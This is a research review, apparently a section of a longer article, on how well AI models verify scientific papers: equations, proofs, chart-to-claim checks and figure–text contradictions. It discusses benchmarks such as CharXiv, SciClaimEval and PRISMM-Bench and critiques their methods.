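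More context did not solve the problem. The team varied the text on each side from 100 to 1,500 words. Some extra context helped the open models Llama and Qwen, but GPT-4o's F1 barely changed, though it became more selective about what it accepted.

These models are all old, and newer ones would probably do better. The labels may also have held the scores down. The PhD students checked that each false version was grammatical and looked different from the original once compiled, but a version that passes both checks can still be mathematically correct. For example, $c/N^{\alpha}$ could pass as a false version of Equation 4, although the two are equal. Many equations in machine learning papers also define something the authors chose, such as a weighting in a loss function, and the surrounding text may not show which of two sensible choices they made.

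Even so, parsing errors can't explain these failures, because the input was clean LaTeX and no parsing was involved. The task is still hard without that source of error.

### Checking proofs in whole papers

In a real review, the model has to follow an argument over many pages without being told which equation is suspicious, and a lemma may be misused long after it was proved. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) try to make this easier in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. They have a language model rewrite the proof as a series of small modules, each with its premises, conclusion and reasoning in ordinary mathematical English. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. Finally, it reviews the complaints and decides which ones count.

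In one example, an early lemma in a competition proof establishes that a set cannot contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later lemma uses it as if it had established the stronger claim that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign. The later module has to state what it takes from the earlier one, so the two versions appear close together and the mismatch is easier to catch.

On short competition proofs, the method and a model that read the whole proof directly each found about 90% of the wrong steps. Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 mathematics papers from arXiv, with 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected, and supplied them as rendered PDFs. On these papers, the method found more of the errors than direct reading at every level of precision, which fits the team's view that long inputs are a large part of the difficulty. The method also makes many more model calls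 per attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

A model rewriting a proof, like one parsing it, may repair a faulty step or introduce a new error. Barkallah and colleagues include an optional loop in which a model compares the rewritten proof with the original and fixes discrepancies. But if the model misread a symbol in the PDF, it may well misread it again during the comparison.

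*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) covers only SPOT's known equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science. It concludes that a single call to a current model per paper would have caught more than half of them. In SPOT's original tests, o3 needed four attempts to find 63% of the equation and proof errors across all fields.

The two figures aren't directly comparable. Google replaced SPOT's strict grader with one that accepts any logically equivalent description of the error, and one of the tool's developers checked every grade. The new grading is arguably fairer, but it raises the score by itself. Newer models may also have seen the retraction notices during training. The share of errors caught doesn't measure how many false complaints an author would have to read to find the true one.

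It is hard to decide how strictly to grade a review of a proof. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests review systems on withdrawn arXiv papers, mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics. One author had withdrawn a paper because of "a flaw in Lemma 9". The automated review described the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 as "not convincingly established" and singled out the intricate algorithm in Lemma 9. The grading model did not count this as an exact match.

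The developers consider the review correct, and it did point to the right lemma. But it doesn't identify a faulty step, and a reviewer could make the same complaint about almost any intricate proof. The withdrawal notice is just as vague, so the two texts don't show whether the system found the flaw or only flagged the part of the argument that was hardest to follow.

A second model can filter out some false complaints. The checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025), which looks for objective mistakes in published machine learning papers, has one model list possible errors and another recheck each one. This should work well against careless reasoning, but it won't help much with parsing errors if both models receive the same text, because a flattened exponent will look just as wrong the second time. The second model would need the page image or the LaTeX source to catch those errors.

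None of these studies tests one model on the same mathematical errors in LaTeX source, parsed text and page images. Lou and colleagues used LaTeX, Son and colleagues used repaired text with images, and Barkallah and colleagues used PDFs, but they also used different models, errors and ways of grading. Their scores therefore can't show how much the input format matters.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run, because arXiv keeps the LaTeX source of most of its papers as well as their earlier versions. A researcher could start from the 109 corrected errors and prepare each faulty version in all three formats. An error that a model finds in the LaTeX but misses in the page images was probably hard to read, while an error it misses in every format was probably hard to judge. Testing the model on the corrected versions too would show how many of its complaints come from the format alone.

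## Checking a claim against a given table or chart

The easiest check for an automated reviewer is deciding whether a given table or figure supports a given claim, such as "A beats B at every size". In this form of guided verification, the model doesn't have to choose the claim or find the evidence, as it would if it had only the paper, so a wrong verdict usually comes from misreading the evidence or reasoning badly about it.

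### The steps of reading a chart

To check the authors' claim against Figure 3 of the invented paper, a model has to:

1. find the panel that plots accuracy against model size, if the figure has several;
2. match the colour or marker of each curve to a method in the legend;
3. read each axis, including whether its scale is linear or logarithmic;
4. estimate the height of both curves at each size;
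5. compare the heights;
6. judge the claim, which is false if B leads at even one size.

Suppose the horizontal axis is logarithmic, as is common in plots of model size. The table shows how mistakes in reading the legend and the axis affect the verdict on the authors' false claim and on a true claim that B is ahead at 9 billion parameters.

| What the model does | Where it thinks each method leads | "A beats B at every size" (false) | "B is ahead at 9B" (true) |
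|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the figure correctly | A below 7B, B above | Refuted | Supported |
| Swaps the two legend entries | B below 7B, A above | Refuted | Refuted |
| Takes the upper curve for A throughout | A everywhere | Supported | Refuted |
| Reads the logarithmic axis as linear | A below about 10B, B above | Refuted | Refuted |

A model that swaps the legend entries gets the true claim wrong. It still rejects the authors' claim, because the curves cross whichever way they are labelled, and a test that scores only verdicts would count that rejection as a success. A model accepts the authors' claim if it correctly identifies A as the upper curve at the left of the plot but then treats the upper curve as A all the way across.

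The axis mistake comes from the spacing of a logarithmic scale, where 7 billion is about 76% of the way from 1 billion to 13 billion. A model that read the scale as linear would place that point at about 10 billion and conclude that A still leads at 9 billion. Misreading the scale can't change which curve is higher at a given point, but it can reverse the verdict on a claim about where a change happens or how steep it is.

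Estimating values from a chart can also hide small differences. At 13 billion parameters, B leads by only 0.8 percentage points, so a model that rounds both curves to 72 will miss the gap. Checking directly which curve is higher would work better.

Some of these steps are much harder for models than others. CharXiv, a widely used benchmark, asks questions about charts from arXiv papers. Its validation set has 1,000 charts, each with four descriptive questions and one reasoning question, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab. *Hierarchical Visual Agent* (2026) sorts the reasoning questions by type and reports that a model without image tools correctly answered 75% of those that asked for a value, 42% of those about the first crossing, drop or similar event, and 29% of those that compared two items. The model's overall score of 46% is far below the current best, but stronger models probably show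 a similar order of difficulty. According to *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026), one reason is that descriptive questions often need only OCR, while reasoning questions require a model to match legend entries to marks across subplots.

*CURV* (2026) tries to separate seeing a chart from reasoning about it. GPT-4o answered 60 CharXiv questions with and without a human's notes on what the chart shows, and with and without reasoning first.

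| | Chart only | Chart with human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 43% | 62% |
| Reasons first | 53% | 87% |

Reading the chart and reasoning about it both matter here, since the notes and the reasoning helped much more together than either did alone. When GPT-4o reasoned without notes, 17 of its 28 wrong answers came from misreading the chart. The benefit from the notes may overstate the importance of reading the chart, because a person who writes down the relevant facts has also worked out which ones are relevant. The sample is small and GPT-4o is an old model.

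### The same numbers as a table and as a chart

*Format Matters* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used two datasets to test whether models reach the same verdict on a claim when identical data is shown as a table or as a chart. SciTabAlign+ has 162 claims about 70 tables from computer science papers, and software drew each table as four kinds of chart: coloured bars, patterned bars, lines, and bars with methods and metrics swapped. ChartMimic+ has 152 claims about 76 bar and line charts whose plotting code was available. The team extracted the data from the code, and annotators wrote one true and one false claim for each chart.

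Twelve open models judged the claims. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "supported" and "refuted". If half the claims are true, a model that gives every claim the same label scores 33.

| Model | SciTabAlign+: table | SciTabAlign+: charts | ChartMimic+: table | ChartMimic+: chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86 | 69 | 92 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 86 | 68 | 93 | 87 |
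| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80 | 58 | 83 | 87 |
| InternVL3-38B | 82 | 63 | 90 | 86 |
| InternVL3-8B | 70 | 56 | 90 | 80 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 57 | 33 | 61 | 33 |

On SciTabAlign+, eleven of the twelve models did better with tables than with charts, by 9 to 23 points, and the twelfth did equally well with both. The kind of chart made little difference. Two master's students who judged a sample of 50 claims scored 94 with tables and 96 with charts, so the charts generally contained what a person needed to judge the claims.

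The largest gap between table and chart scores, LLaVA-v1.6-34B's, should be ignored because its chart score of 33 is what a model gets by repeating one label. The correlation between its table and chart answers on ChartMimic+ is also undefined, which would happen if one set of answers never varied. For the stronger models, the gap on SciTabAlign+ is 18 to 20 points.

It falls to between 2 and 6 points on ChartMimic+ for the three largest Qwen and InternVL models. The way the claims were written may explain this. Annotators wrote the ChartMimic+ claims while looking at the chart, while most SciTabAlign+ claims were originally written about a table, which software later turned into a chart. A 0.3-point difference is obvious in a table but easy to overlook in an automatically drawn bar chart, even if a careful person can find it.

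Input format also confounds the comparison between tables and charts. The models received tables as text, free of parsing errors, and charts as images. Image input can lower a model's score even when the model reads the image correctly, as happened in the arithmetic tests.

*SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset, gives both tables and figures as images. It has 1,664 pairs of claims and evidence from 180 papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine. On the test set, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 82 on tables and 75 on figures, and Qwen3-VL-30B scored 75 and 66. People scored 88 and 90 on a small sample. The claims about tables differ from those about figures, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the models' smaller gap here suggests that the text format accounted for part of the larger gap in the earlier results.

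All the models did better with both the chart and the table than with the chart alone. Compared with the table alone, results were mixed. On SciTabAlign+, InternVL3-38B rose from 82 with the table to 89 with both, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 80 to 76. Putting the plotted values in an appendix table would therefore probably also help a reviewer that reads figures.

### Looking for the cause inside the models

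A model that does badly with charts may fail to extract the information, or may extract it but not use it. Kumar, Ho and colleagues argue for the second explanation in *Encoded but Not Routed* (June 2026). They examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and InternVL3-8B on the 162 claims from SciTabAlign+.

Their main tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. At each layer, it computes

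$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is a vector from that layer, $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled claims, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability that the evidence supports the claim. If the probe works, the vectors contain information about the correct verdict in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

Kumar and colleagues trained some probes on the vector from the prompt's last token, where the model begins its answer, and others on the average vector over all the prompt's tokens, including those from the image. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random supported claim above a random refuted one, which is 50% for guessing. The ranges below cover the three models.

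| Evidence | Last token of the prompt | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 72–83% | 65–70% |
| Coloured bar chart | 62–72% | 87–89% |

For charts, the averaged vectors predicted the verdict more accurately than the last token or the models' own answers did. With InternVL3-8B, the probe was right on 83% of the claims about coloured bar charts, while the model was right on 56%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models encode the chart's information but don't pass it to the point where they form a verdict. In the final layer of the Qwen models, the last token gave image tokens only 4% to 11% of the attention they would get if it were spread evenly, compared with 93% in InternVL3-8B. The team infers that the Qwen models largely bypass the chart, and that InternVL3-8B attends to it without using it.

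The probes picked up something from the images, because probes trained on the claims alone reached only 58% to 67%. However, they may have used something simpler than the result of reading the chart and checking the claim against it. The averaged signal was present at every layer, including the earliest, where the model has had little opportunity to compare the claim with the chart.

One possible explanation is overlap between claims. Each table has more than two claims on average, and Kumar and colleagues held out one claim at a time, so the probe often trained on other claims about the same chart. If the labels of those claims are related, for example because one claim is an altered copy of another, the probe could use that relation to predict the held-out label. The team checked that probes trained on shuffled labels fell to chance, but shuffling would also destroy any such relation. Overlap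 can't be the whole explanation, because the tables have it too and the averaged probe did poorly on them. Holding out all the claims about a chart together would show how much overlap contributes.

The "not routed" part of the title has weaker support. The prompt told the models to think step by step before answering, so they start their explanation at the last prompt token and give the verdict later. They can attend to the chart again with each word they write, so information missing at the last prompt token could still reach the verdict. The attention measurements have the same limitation.

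Unsurprisingly, a probe trained on 161 labelled claims beats a model that received no labelled claims. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they chose the best layer using the test data, which inflates the scores.

The models' written answers fit misreading the chart at least as well as ignoring it. Kumar and colleagues examined five failures by Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that the main problem was invented values or items that weren't in the chart. Asking the models to describe the chart first lowered macro-F1 by 13.5 points for the smaller Qwen model and 3.3 for the larger one, but raised it by 4.6 for InternVL3-8B. Kumar and colleagues think the Qwen models ignored the chart and made up descriptions of it, but a model that used the chart but misread it would produce the same result.

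For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, even the gap depends on the setup. With coloured bars, it was 19 points in *Format Matters* but under 5 when Kumar and colleagues ran the same claims with a slightly different prompt. A stronger test of their explanation would change the model's internal state, for example by increasing attention to the image tokens, and measure whether its verdicts improve.

### Finding the right panel and saying no

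Scientific figures often have many panels, so a model that has the right figure may still look at the wrong panel. *MuSciClaims* (Lal, Kashi and colleagues, 2025) uses 505 claims from physics, chemistry and biology papers, each clearly supported by a figure. Annotators altered each claim to contradict its figure, for example by changing "high concentration" to "low concentration". The team also paired each claim with an unrelated figure from the same paper. Models label each of the resulting 1,515 claim–figure pairs as supported, contradicted or neutral.

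| Model | Supported claims recognised | Contradicted claims recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 84% | 57% |
| InternVL3-38B | 79% | 64% |
| o3 | 74% | 61% |

Every model in the table was better at confirming true claims than at rejecting false ones. This bias is particularly harmful in a reviewer, because most claims in a paper are true and a model can look reliable by agreeing with them. A reviewer with GPT-4o's rates would recognise fewer than a quarter of the contradictions between a claim and a figure, even when it had the right figure. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were less biased but still missed about 40%.

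When Lal and colleagues asked four models to name the relevant panels for the biology claims, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finding 80% of them, but 38% of the panels it named were irrelevant. Having to name panels first lowered the F1 of GPT-4o's verdicts from 0.56 to 0.47. In a smaller test with 101 examples, telling the models which panel to use improved their verdicts, and giving them only that panel helped more. Cropping had a similar effect in the earlier tests with crowded document pages.

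Models can get part of their score without reading the chart. GPT-4o, answering directly, had an F1 of 0.50 with only the caption and 0.52 with the caption and figure. Captions often make it easy to spot an unrelated figure, and they can repeat part of a result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained more from the figure, rising from 0.58 to 0.68.

*SciVer* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) made the search harder by supplying paragraphs, tables and charts with each claim. It contains 3,000 claims about 1,113 computer science papers, and half the claims are false. The best of 21 models, o4-mini, judged 78% correctly, compared with 94% for two experts on a sample of 40 claims.

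Wang and colleagues sorted 100 mistakes by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The most common, at 32%, was failing to find or consider all the relevant evidence. Misreading charts and tables accounted for 21%, faulty multi-step reasoning for 17%, and relying too heavily on the text for 12%. When they gave the model only the evidence it needed, its accuracy rose from 70% to 75%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 64% to 73%. These gains are substantial given that the full input averaged under 600 words and one or two tables or charts, far less than a model would have to search in a whole paper.

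SciVer told models to be sceptical and to reject a claim if any evidence was missing. That may have reduced their tendency to agree with claims, so the accuracy scores don't show how strong the tendency would be with a neutral prompt.

A good way to detect a model that agrees with any claim is to keep the claim fixed and change the evidence. In *SciClaimEval*, Ho and colleagues edited figures by swapping legend labels, flipping graphs, moving data points or adjusting axes, so that a true claim became false. They counted how often a model judged both versions correctly. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, and a model that always answers "supported" would never do so.

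On the test figures, o4-mini had a macro-F1 of 75 but got both versions right in only 53% of the pairs. The legend swaps are the closest published equivalent to the mistakes described for Figure 3, because they change only a few pixels but reverse the meaning. Across the validation and test sets, o4-mini got both versions right for 61% of the 103 legend swaps and Qwen3-VL-30B for 35%. In the remaining cases, the model either rejected the real figure or missed that the altered one had a different meaning.

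*M2-Verify* (2026) criticises MuSciClaims and SciVer for being small and covering a narrow range of subjects, and introduces a collection of 469,000 examples from 16 fields.

### Frontier models in 2026

Most of the models above are now old, and chart reading has improved quickly. GPT-4o scored 47% on CharXiv's reasoning questions and 85% on its descriptive ones when the benchmark came out in 2024. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the best model scored 93% on CharXiv. If that score includes the descriptive questions, the improvement is smaller than the jump from 47% suggests, but still large.

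Some of the improvement may not carry over to new questions. Mercor, a company that sells data to AI developers, made an extended version of CharXiv and published scores on both versions.

| Model | Original CharXiv | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 94.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1% | 82.9% |

The models may have seen the original questions during training, or the new ones may be harder. Still, the models of 2024 could not have come close to scores in the low 80s.

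Chartography tests charts that professionals use at work, such as survival curves, contour maps and wind roses. It has 100 questions written by specialists, and models answer without tools for cropping or zooming. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, 45%, and scored 39.5% at its default reasoning setting. Garre and colleagues at the data company Surge AI kept a question only if at least one frontier model failed it during development. The low scores therefore show that some charts are still hard for models, but they don't measure how often models misread charts in general.

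Models often picked the right curve but misjudged its position, for example by reading a peak two gridlines too low. Possible causes include choosing the wrong interval between axis labels and treating a nonlinear scale as linear. In a diagram of flows between sectors, every model identified the largest flow into one sector but missed the three thinner ones beside it.

More reasoning helped in 11 of 12 comparisons, with a median gain of 4.5 points across all 12. But the models often reasoned from a misread value instead of looking at the chart again. An author may find a review comment based on such a misreading hard to dismiss, because every step after the misreading can be correct.

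For a plot as simple as Figure 3, a current frontier model with a sharp image would probably see that the curves cross. It would be more likely to misread survival curves in a medical paper or contour maps in an engineering paper. These newer tests don't supply the same data as both a table and a chart, so it is uncertain whether the gap between the two has closed. Testing current models on the 162 claims from *Format Matters*, with the tables also supplied as images, would answer that directly.

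## Finding a contradiction between a figure and the text

In the invented paper, the claim "A beats B at every size" may be pages away from Figure 3, and a reviewer has to notice without being prompted that the two conflict. To test whether models can do this, researchers need papers with known contradictions. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) collects 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers pointed out in 353 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025.

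Authors usually correct such errors when they reply to reviewers, so the team used only rejected or withdrawn papers whose authors had not replied. A language model picked out 6,056 possible inconsistencies from 18,009 reviews, and one annotator checked candidates against the PDFs, keeping factual conflicts that a reader could locate on the page and recognise without deep expertise. The benchmark is therefore weighted towards errors that are easy to confirm once pointed out. Reviewers flagged at least one inconsistency in 17.0% of ICLR 2025 submissions.

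Only 21.9% of the 384 inconsistencies are between a figure and the text. Another 23.7% are within a single figure, and some conflict only with what a reader would expect. For example, in one bar chart of successful attacks on a chatbot, the error bars extend below zero, although a count cannot be negative. Zhuang and colleagues used a narrower definition when they searched reviews for mismatches. They counted a reviewer's complaint if the text described something missing from the figure or the figure showed something the text didn't explain, but not if the complaint was about the figure alone.

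### Three tasks, and the clues in their answers

PRISMM-Bench turns the inconsistencies into multiple-choice questions with four options:

- In *identification*, the model chooses the statement that describes the inconsistency.
- In *remedy*, it chooses the change that would fix it.
- In *pair matching*, it sees one element of the paper and chooses which of four others conflicts with it. This task covers 192 inconsistencies, and the wrong options come from the same paper, usually from nearby pages.

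At first the answer options were ordinary sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 79.4% of the inconsistencies when it saw the relevant parts of the paper, and still identified 57.6% when it saw only the question and the options. Guessing would give 25%, so the model was evidently using clues in the wording, such as the length of the correct answer.

Making the options equally long reduced the score without the paper to 48.1%, and cutting them to short phrases reduced it to 38.2%. Selch and colleagues finally recast every option as JSON, a format made of labelled fields. For the invented paper, the correct option might be:

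```
{
  "letter": "B",
  "attribute": "accuracy",
  "claim": {"source": "text", "statement": "A always higher"},
  "evidence": {"source": "figure_3", "statement": "curves cross"}
}
```

All four options have the same fields, with statements of two or three words, so a model has few differences in style to exploit. With these options, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell to 34.0% without the paper, and from 79.4% to 69.5% with the relevant parts of the paper. The model had presumably earned some of the lost points by using cues in the wording, but such short options may also be harder to understand.

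### Accuracy falls as the model sees more of the paper

The team tested 21 models with three amounts of context: only the conflicting parts, the full pages that contain them, and the whole paper. The table shows identification scores with the JSON options and, where the team measured them, scores without the paper.

| Model | No paper | Conflicting parts | Full pages | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
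| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | – | 63.8% | 58.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.8% | 65.9% | 54.7% | 39.8% |
| GLM-4.5V | – | 51.8% | 45.8% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 36.5% | 49.7% | 44.0% | 35.4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 26.3% | 54.4% | 40.9% | 33.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only two points higher with the whole paper than with no paper, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored slightly lower with it. For these two models, 25% is too low a baseline, and the whole paper seems to have given them almost no usable evidence. GPT-5 probably did benefit from the paper, but we can't tell how much without its no-paper score.

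The length of the paper is only one possible reason for the drop. To fit a whole paper into the models' input, the team joined its pages into five collages, so a 16-page paper had three or four pages in each image. As with PaperScorer's tiled pages, small print may have become illegible, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the difficulty of searching a long document. The team varied the resolution of the conflicting parts, which made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but didn't vary the resolution of the collages.

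Multiple choice also makes the task easier, because the correct answer is always one of the options. In a smaller test, models described the inconsistency in their own words after seeing only the conflicting parts, and three judge models rated the descriptions from 1 to 5. GPT-5's answers scored above 3 in 42% to 58% of cases, depending on the judge. The judges disagreed about rankings and tended to favour models from their own family, which is one reason the team kept multiple choice for the main benchmark.

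### A small comparison with people

Eight researchers, seven at PhD level and one postdoc, each answered ten identification questions. They saw just the conflicting parts of the paper for five questions and the whole paper for the other five. They read the answer options as ordinary sentences instead of JSON, because JSON takes practice to read.

| | No paper | Conflicting parts | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
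| People, ordinary sentences | 27.5% | 77.5% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary sentences | 70.1% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, JSON | 37.3% | 65.8% | 37.8% |

Selch and colleagues conclude that people substantially outperform current models, but that conclusion depends on comparing people who read sentences with models that read JSON. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the same sentences, it scored higher than the people. That comparison isn't fair either, because the model could answer 70.1% of the questions without the paper. People scored close to chance without it, so their other scores must have come mostly from reading the paper.

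In the whole-paper condition, people opened the original PDF at full sharpness, with instructions naming the figure and lines to check, while the models received collages and no directions. Each human score with context comes from only 40 answers, so the true rate behind the 65.0% could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%.

All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier. Selch and colleagues' project page has no leaderboard, and there appear to be no published multiple-choice scores for models released in 2026. However, newer models have reviewed some of the same papers in a harder test.

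### Reviewing whole papers without a hint

A multiple-choice question about an inconsistency reveals that one exists. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) removed this hint in *When Figures Disagree with Text* by giving six models complete papers from PRISMM-Bench and asking for a normal peer review. They call this autonomous verification, because the model must choose what to check. Telling the model that an error exists, as PRISMM-Bench does, already counts as guided verification.

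The team chose 31 papers with a documented flaw in a figure. In one paper, a diagram shows a photograph going into a setup that, according to the caption, handles textual input. The team asked each model for a thorough, critical review and told it not to assume that the paper contained an error. Each model reviewed each paper up to eight times, for a total of 1,445 reviews.

| How far the review got | Share of reviews |
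|---|---|
| Did not mention the flawed figure | 39.4% |
| Mentioned it without raising a concern | 34.2% |
| Raised a concern, but not an accepted diagnosis | 23.2% |
| Accepted as diagnosing the documented contradiction | 3.3% |

The models mentioned the flawed figure in 60.6% of the reviews but diagnosed the problem in very few. A mention is weak evidence that a model detected a possible flaw. In 25 of the papers, Zhang and colleagues compared the flawed figure with the nearest sound one, and the models mentioned them about equally often (57.9% for the flawed figure and 53.6% for the sound one).

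Most of the concerns were not about a contradiction either. The software counted a concern whenever the sentence naming the figure was a question or contained a word such as "not" or "unclear". Another model examined 276 reviews with a concern that the graders had rejected and found that only 30.4% claimed any conflict between two parts of the paper. A reviewer of the invented paper might similarly ask why Figure 3 has no error bars without mentioning that the curves cross.

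In half of the reviews, a coloured border surrounded either the flawed figure or an unrelated one. Bordering the flawed figure raised diagnosis by only 1.1 points compared with bordering the unrelated one, well within the variation between repeated runs on identical files.

The study doesn't compare the models with human reviewers. Each flaw is in the dataset because at least one reviewer noticed it, but other reviewers of the same paper may have missed it. The chance that a typical human reviewer would find one of these flaws is therefore unknown. The original reviews are also public, and if they were in the models' training data, the models' scores would tend to be higher.

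### How reliable the 3.3% is

Two language models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.4, graded each review. They accepted a diagnosis only if both agreed that the review identified the documented contradiction and both quoted the words that did so. Two members of the team then audited 100 reviews without knowing which model had written them or how the graders had voted. The sample included 20 of the 47 accepted diagnoses. The auditors could reach a decision on 19 of these, and both confirmed only 10. There was no rejected review that both auditors confirmed.

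If the same proportion held for all 47, the true rate would be about 1.7%, but 19 reviews are too few for a precise correction. The true rate could also be higher than 3.3%, because that figure counts the 175 reviews the graders left unresolved as failures. Counting them all as successes would give 15.4%, an extreme upper limit.

Some of the documented flaws are also debatable. One paper accounts for 10 of the 47 accepted diagnoses. Its table counts how often a search procedure chose each set of inputs, while its figure shows how well the trained systems performed. The two rank the sets differently, but they measure different things, so this isn't necessarily a contradiction. Without that paper, the rate falls to 2.65%.

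Only 13 of the 31 flaws conflict with an explicit claim elsewhere in the paper. In the other 18, the figure conflicts with an expectation, such as what a clear or correct plot should show. Many of these would fall outside Zhuang and colleagues' definition and what the study's title suggests. The models diagnosed 4.9% of the conflicts with explicit claims and 2.0% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

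Planting errors in manuscripts would avoid disputes about what counts as an error. *Beyond Imitation* describes a benchmark that uses software to insert contradictions into manuscripts, then checks whether a review system finds them while writing an ordinary review. The developers can control the type and severity of each error and easily add new papers, but a system could cheat by finding the original paper online and comparing it with the altered version. Selch and colleagues warn that artificial errors are often more obvious than real ones.

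### Other searches for unnamed errors

Models also did poorly on two tests that used different kinds of error and required searching a whole paper. *Not Search, but Scan* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces *ScholScan*, a benchmark of 1,800 questions about 715 papers. A typical question asks the model to assess the methods section for measurement problems, without naming the problem. The best score was 19.2 out of 100 with page images and 30.3 with extracted text.

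A model that identifies the error still loses points for citing the wrong evidence, reasoning incompletely, or listing unrelated errors, so these scores don't measure the share of errors found. The questions are easier than a neutral review request because they often name a section and a type of problem. Li and colleagues created many of the errors by having a model edit sentences, so the benchmark mostly tests searching rather than figure reading.

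*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a small test on studies of microbes and cancer. A human evaluator had found 13 contradictions in the papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 found one of them, and the other models found none. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported one invented or misunderstood contradiction, GPT-5 reported two and GPT-5 Nano reported four. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 found some contradictions that the human had missed, so scoring models against one person's list can understate their performance.

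### Adding one kind of help at a time

Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment on the same 31 papers to find out what was stopping the models. Each version of the experiment added one kind of help, and each of the six models reviewed every paper once, giving 186 reviews per version.

| What the model received besides the paper | Accepted diagnoses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.3% | 1.1–8.1% |
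| An instruction to check all figures and tables for contradictions | 7.0% | 2.7–12.4% |
| The name and page of the flawed figure | 20.4% | 13.4–28.5% |
| The name and page, and a question about consistency | 17.2% | 10.2–25.3% |
| A crop of the flawed figure, placed beside its caption | 3.2% | 0.5–6.5% |
| The same crop, elsewhere on the page | 1.6% | 0.0–3.8% |
| The same crop, beside the disputed text | 3.2% | 1.1–6.5% |
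| A shortlist of three figures or tables chosen by the model | 4.8% | 1.6–8.6% |

Naming the figure in the prompt made a large difference, even with no mention of a problem in it. The other changes gave no clear gain. The instruction to look for contradictions may have helped a little, though less than naming the figure, since the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 9.

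The crops failed, although in Xia and colleagues' experiment cropping a relevant passage helped a model far more than drawing a red box around it. That model had a question to answer, which indicated what to look for in the crop. A reviewer shown an extra copy of Figure 3 on the page has no such question, and so no reason to compare the curves with a sentence in the introduction.

For 14 papers, Zhang and colleagues gave the model a crop of the flawed element beside the text it conflicted with. The model no longer had to search for the conflict, yet the rate of accepted diagnoses was only 15.5%. On the same papers, the rate was 22.6% when they named the figure and 2.4% when they gave no help. Fourteen papers are too few to distinguish 15.5% from 22.6%, but showing the model both sides of the conflict clearly wasn't enough in most cases.

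Naming a figure in the prompt may also work partly by hinting that something is wrong with it. The share of reviews that raised a concern about the figure rose from 19.9% to 82.3% when the prompt named it. None of the prompts named a sound figure, so the study doesn't show how often the models would have reported a false contradiction in one.

The models may have become more likely to allege contradictions in general. Two other language models read the reviews without seeing the answer key and judged whether each one claimed that two parts of the paper contradicted each other. The share that did rose from 22.6% with no help to 44.1% with the figure named, and to 53.8% when the prompt also asked about consistency. Adding the consistency question did not measurably increase accepted diagnoses of the documented flaws, though some of the additional complaints may have been valid criticisms missing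 from the answer key.

No human audited this second experiment. If the graders were more lenient when a review discussed the right figure at length, their leniency would inflate the gain from naming it. Even if half of the accepted diagnoses were wrong, as in the first audit, naming the figure would still help, provided that the errors were spread evenly between the versions, which remains an assumption.

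### Differences between the models

Results vary widely around the averages. The first two columns below come from the 1,445 open-ended reviews, about 240 for each model. The last two come from the second experiment and are based on only 31 reviews per model and version.

| Model | Mentioned the figure | Diagnosed the flaw | Diagnosed, no help | Diagnosed, figure named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8% | 15.3% | 16.1% | 45.2% |
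| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 2.9% | 9.7% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 73.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 54.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 37 of the 47 accepted diagnoses in the open-ended reviews. Without it, the rate falls from 3.3% to 0.8%. The 3.3% rate therefore applies to this mixture of models, half of which are small and cheap, rather than to automated reviewers in general.

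GPT-5.4 mentioned the flawed figure far more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but diagnosed the flaw less often. Ranking reviewers by how many figures they discuss would put these two in the wrong order.

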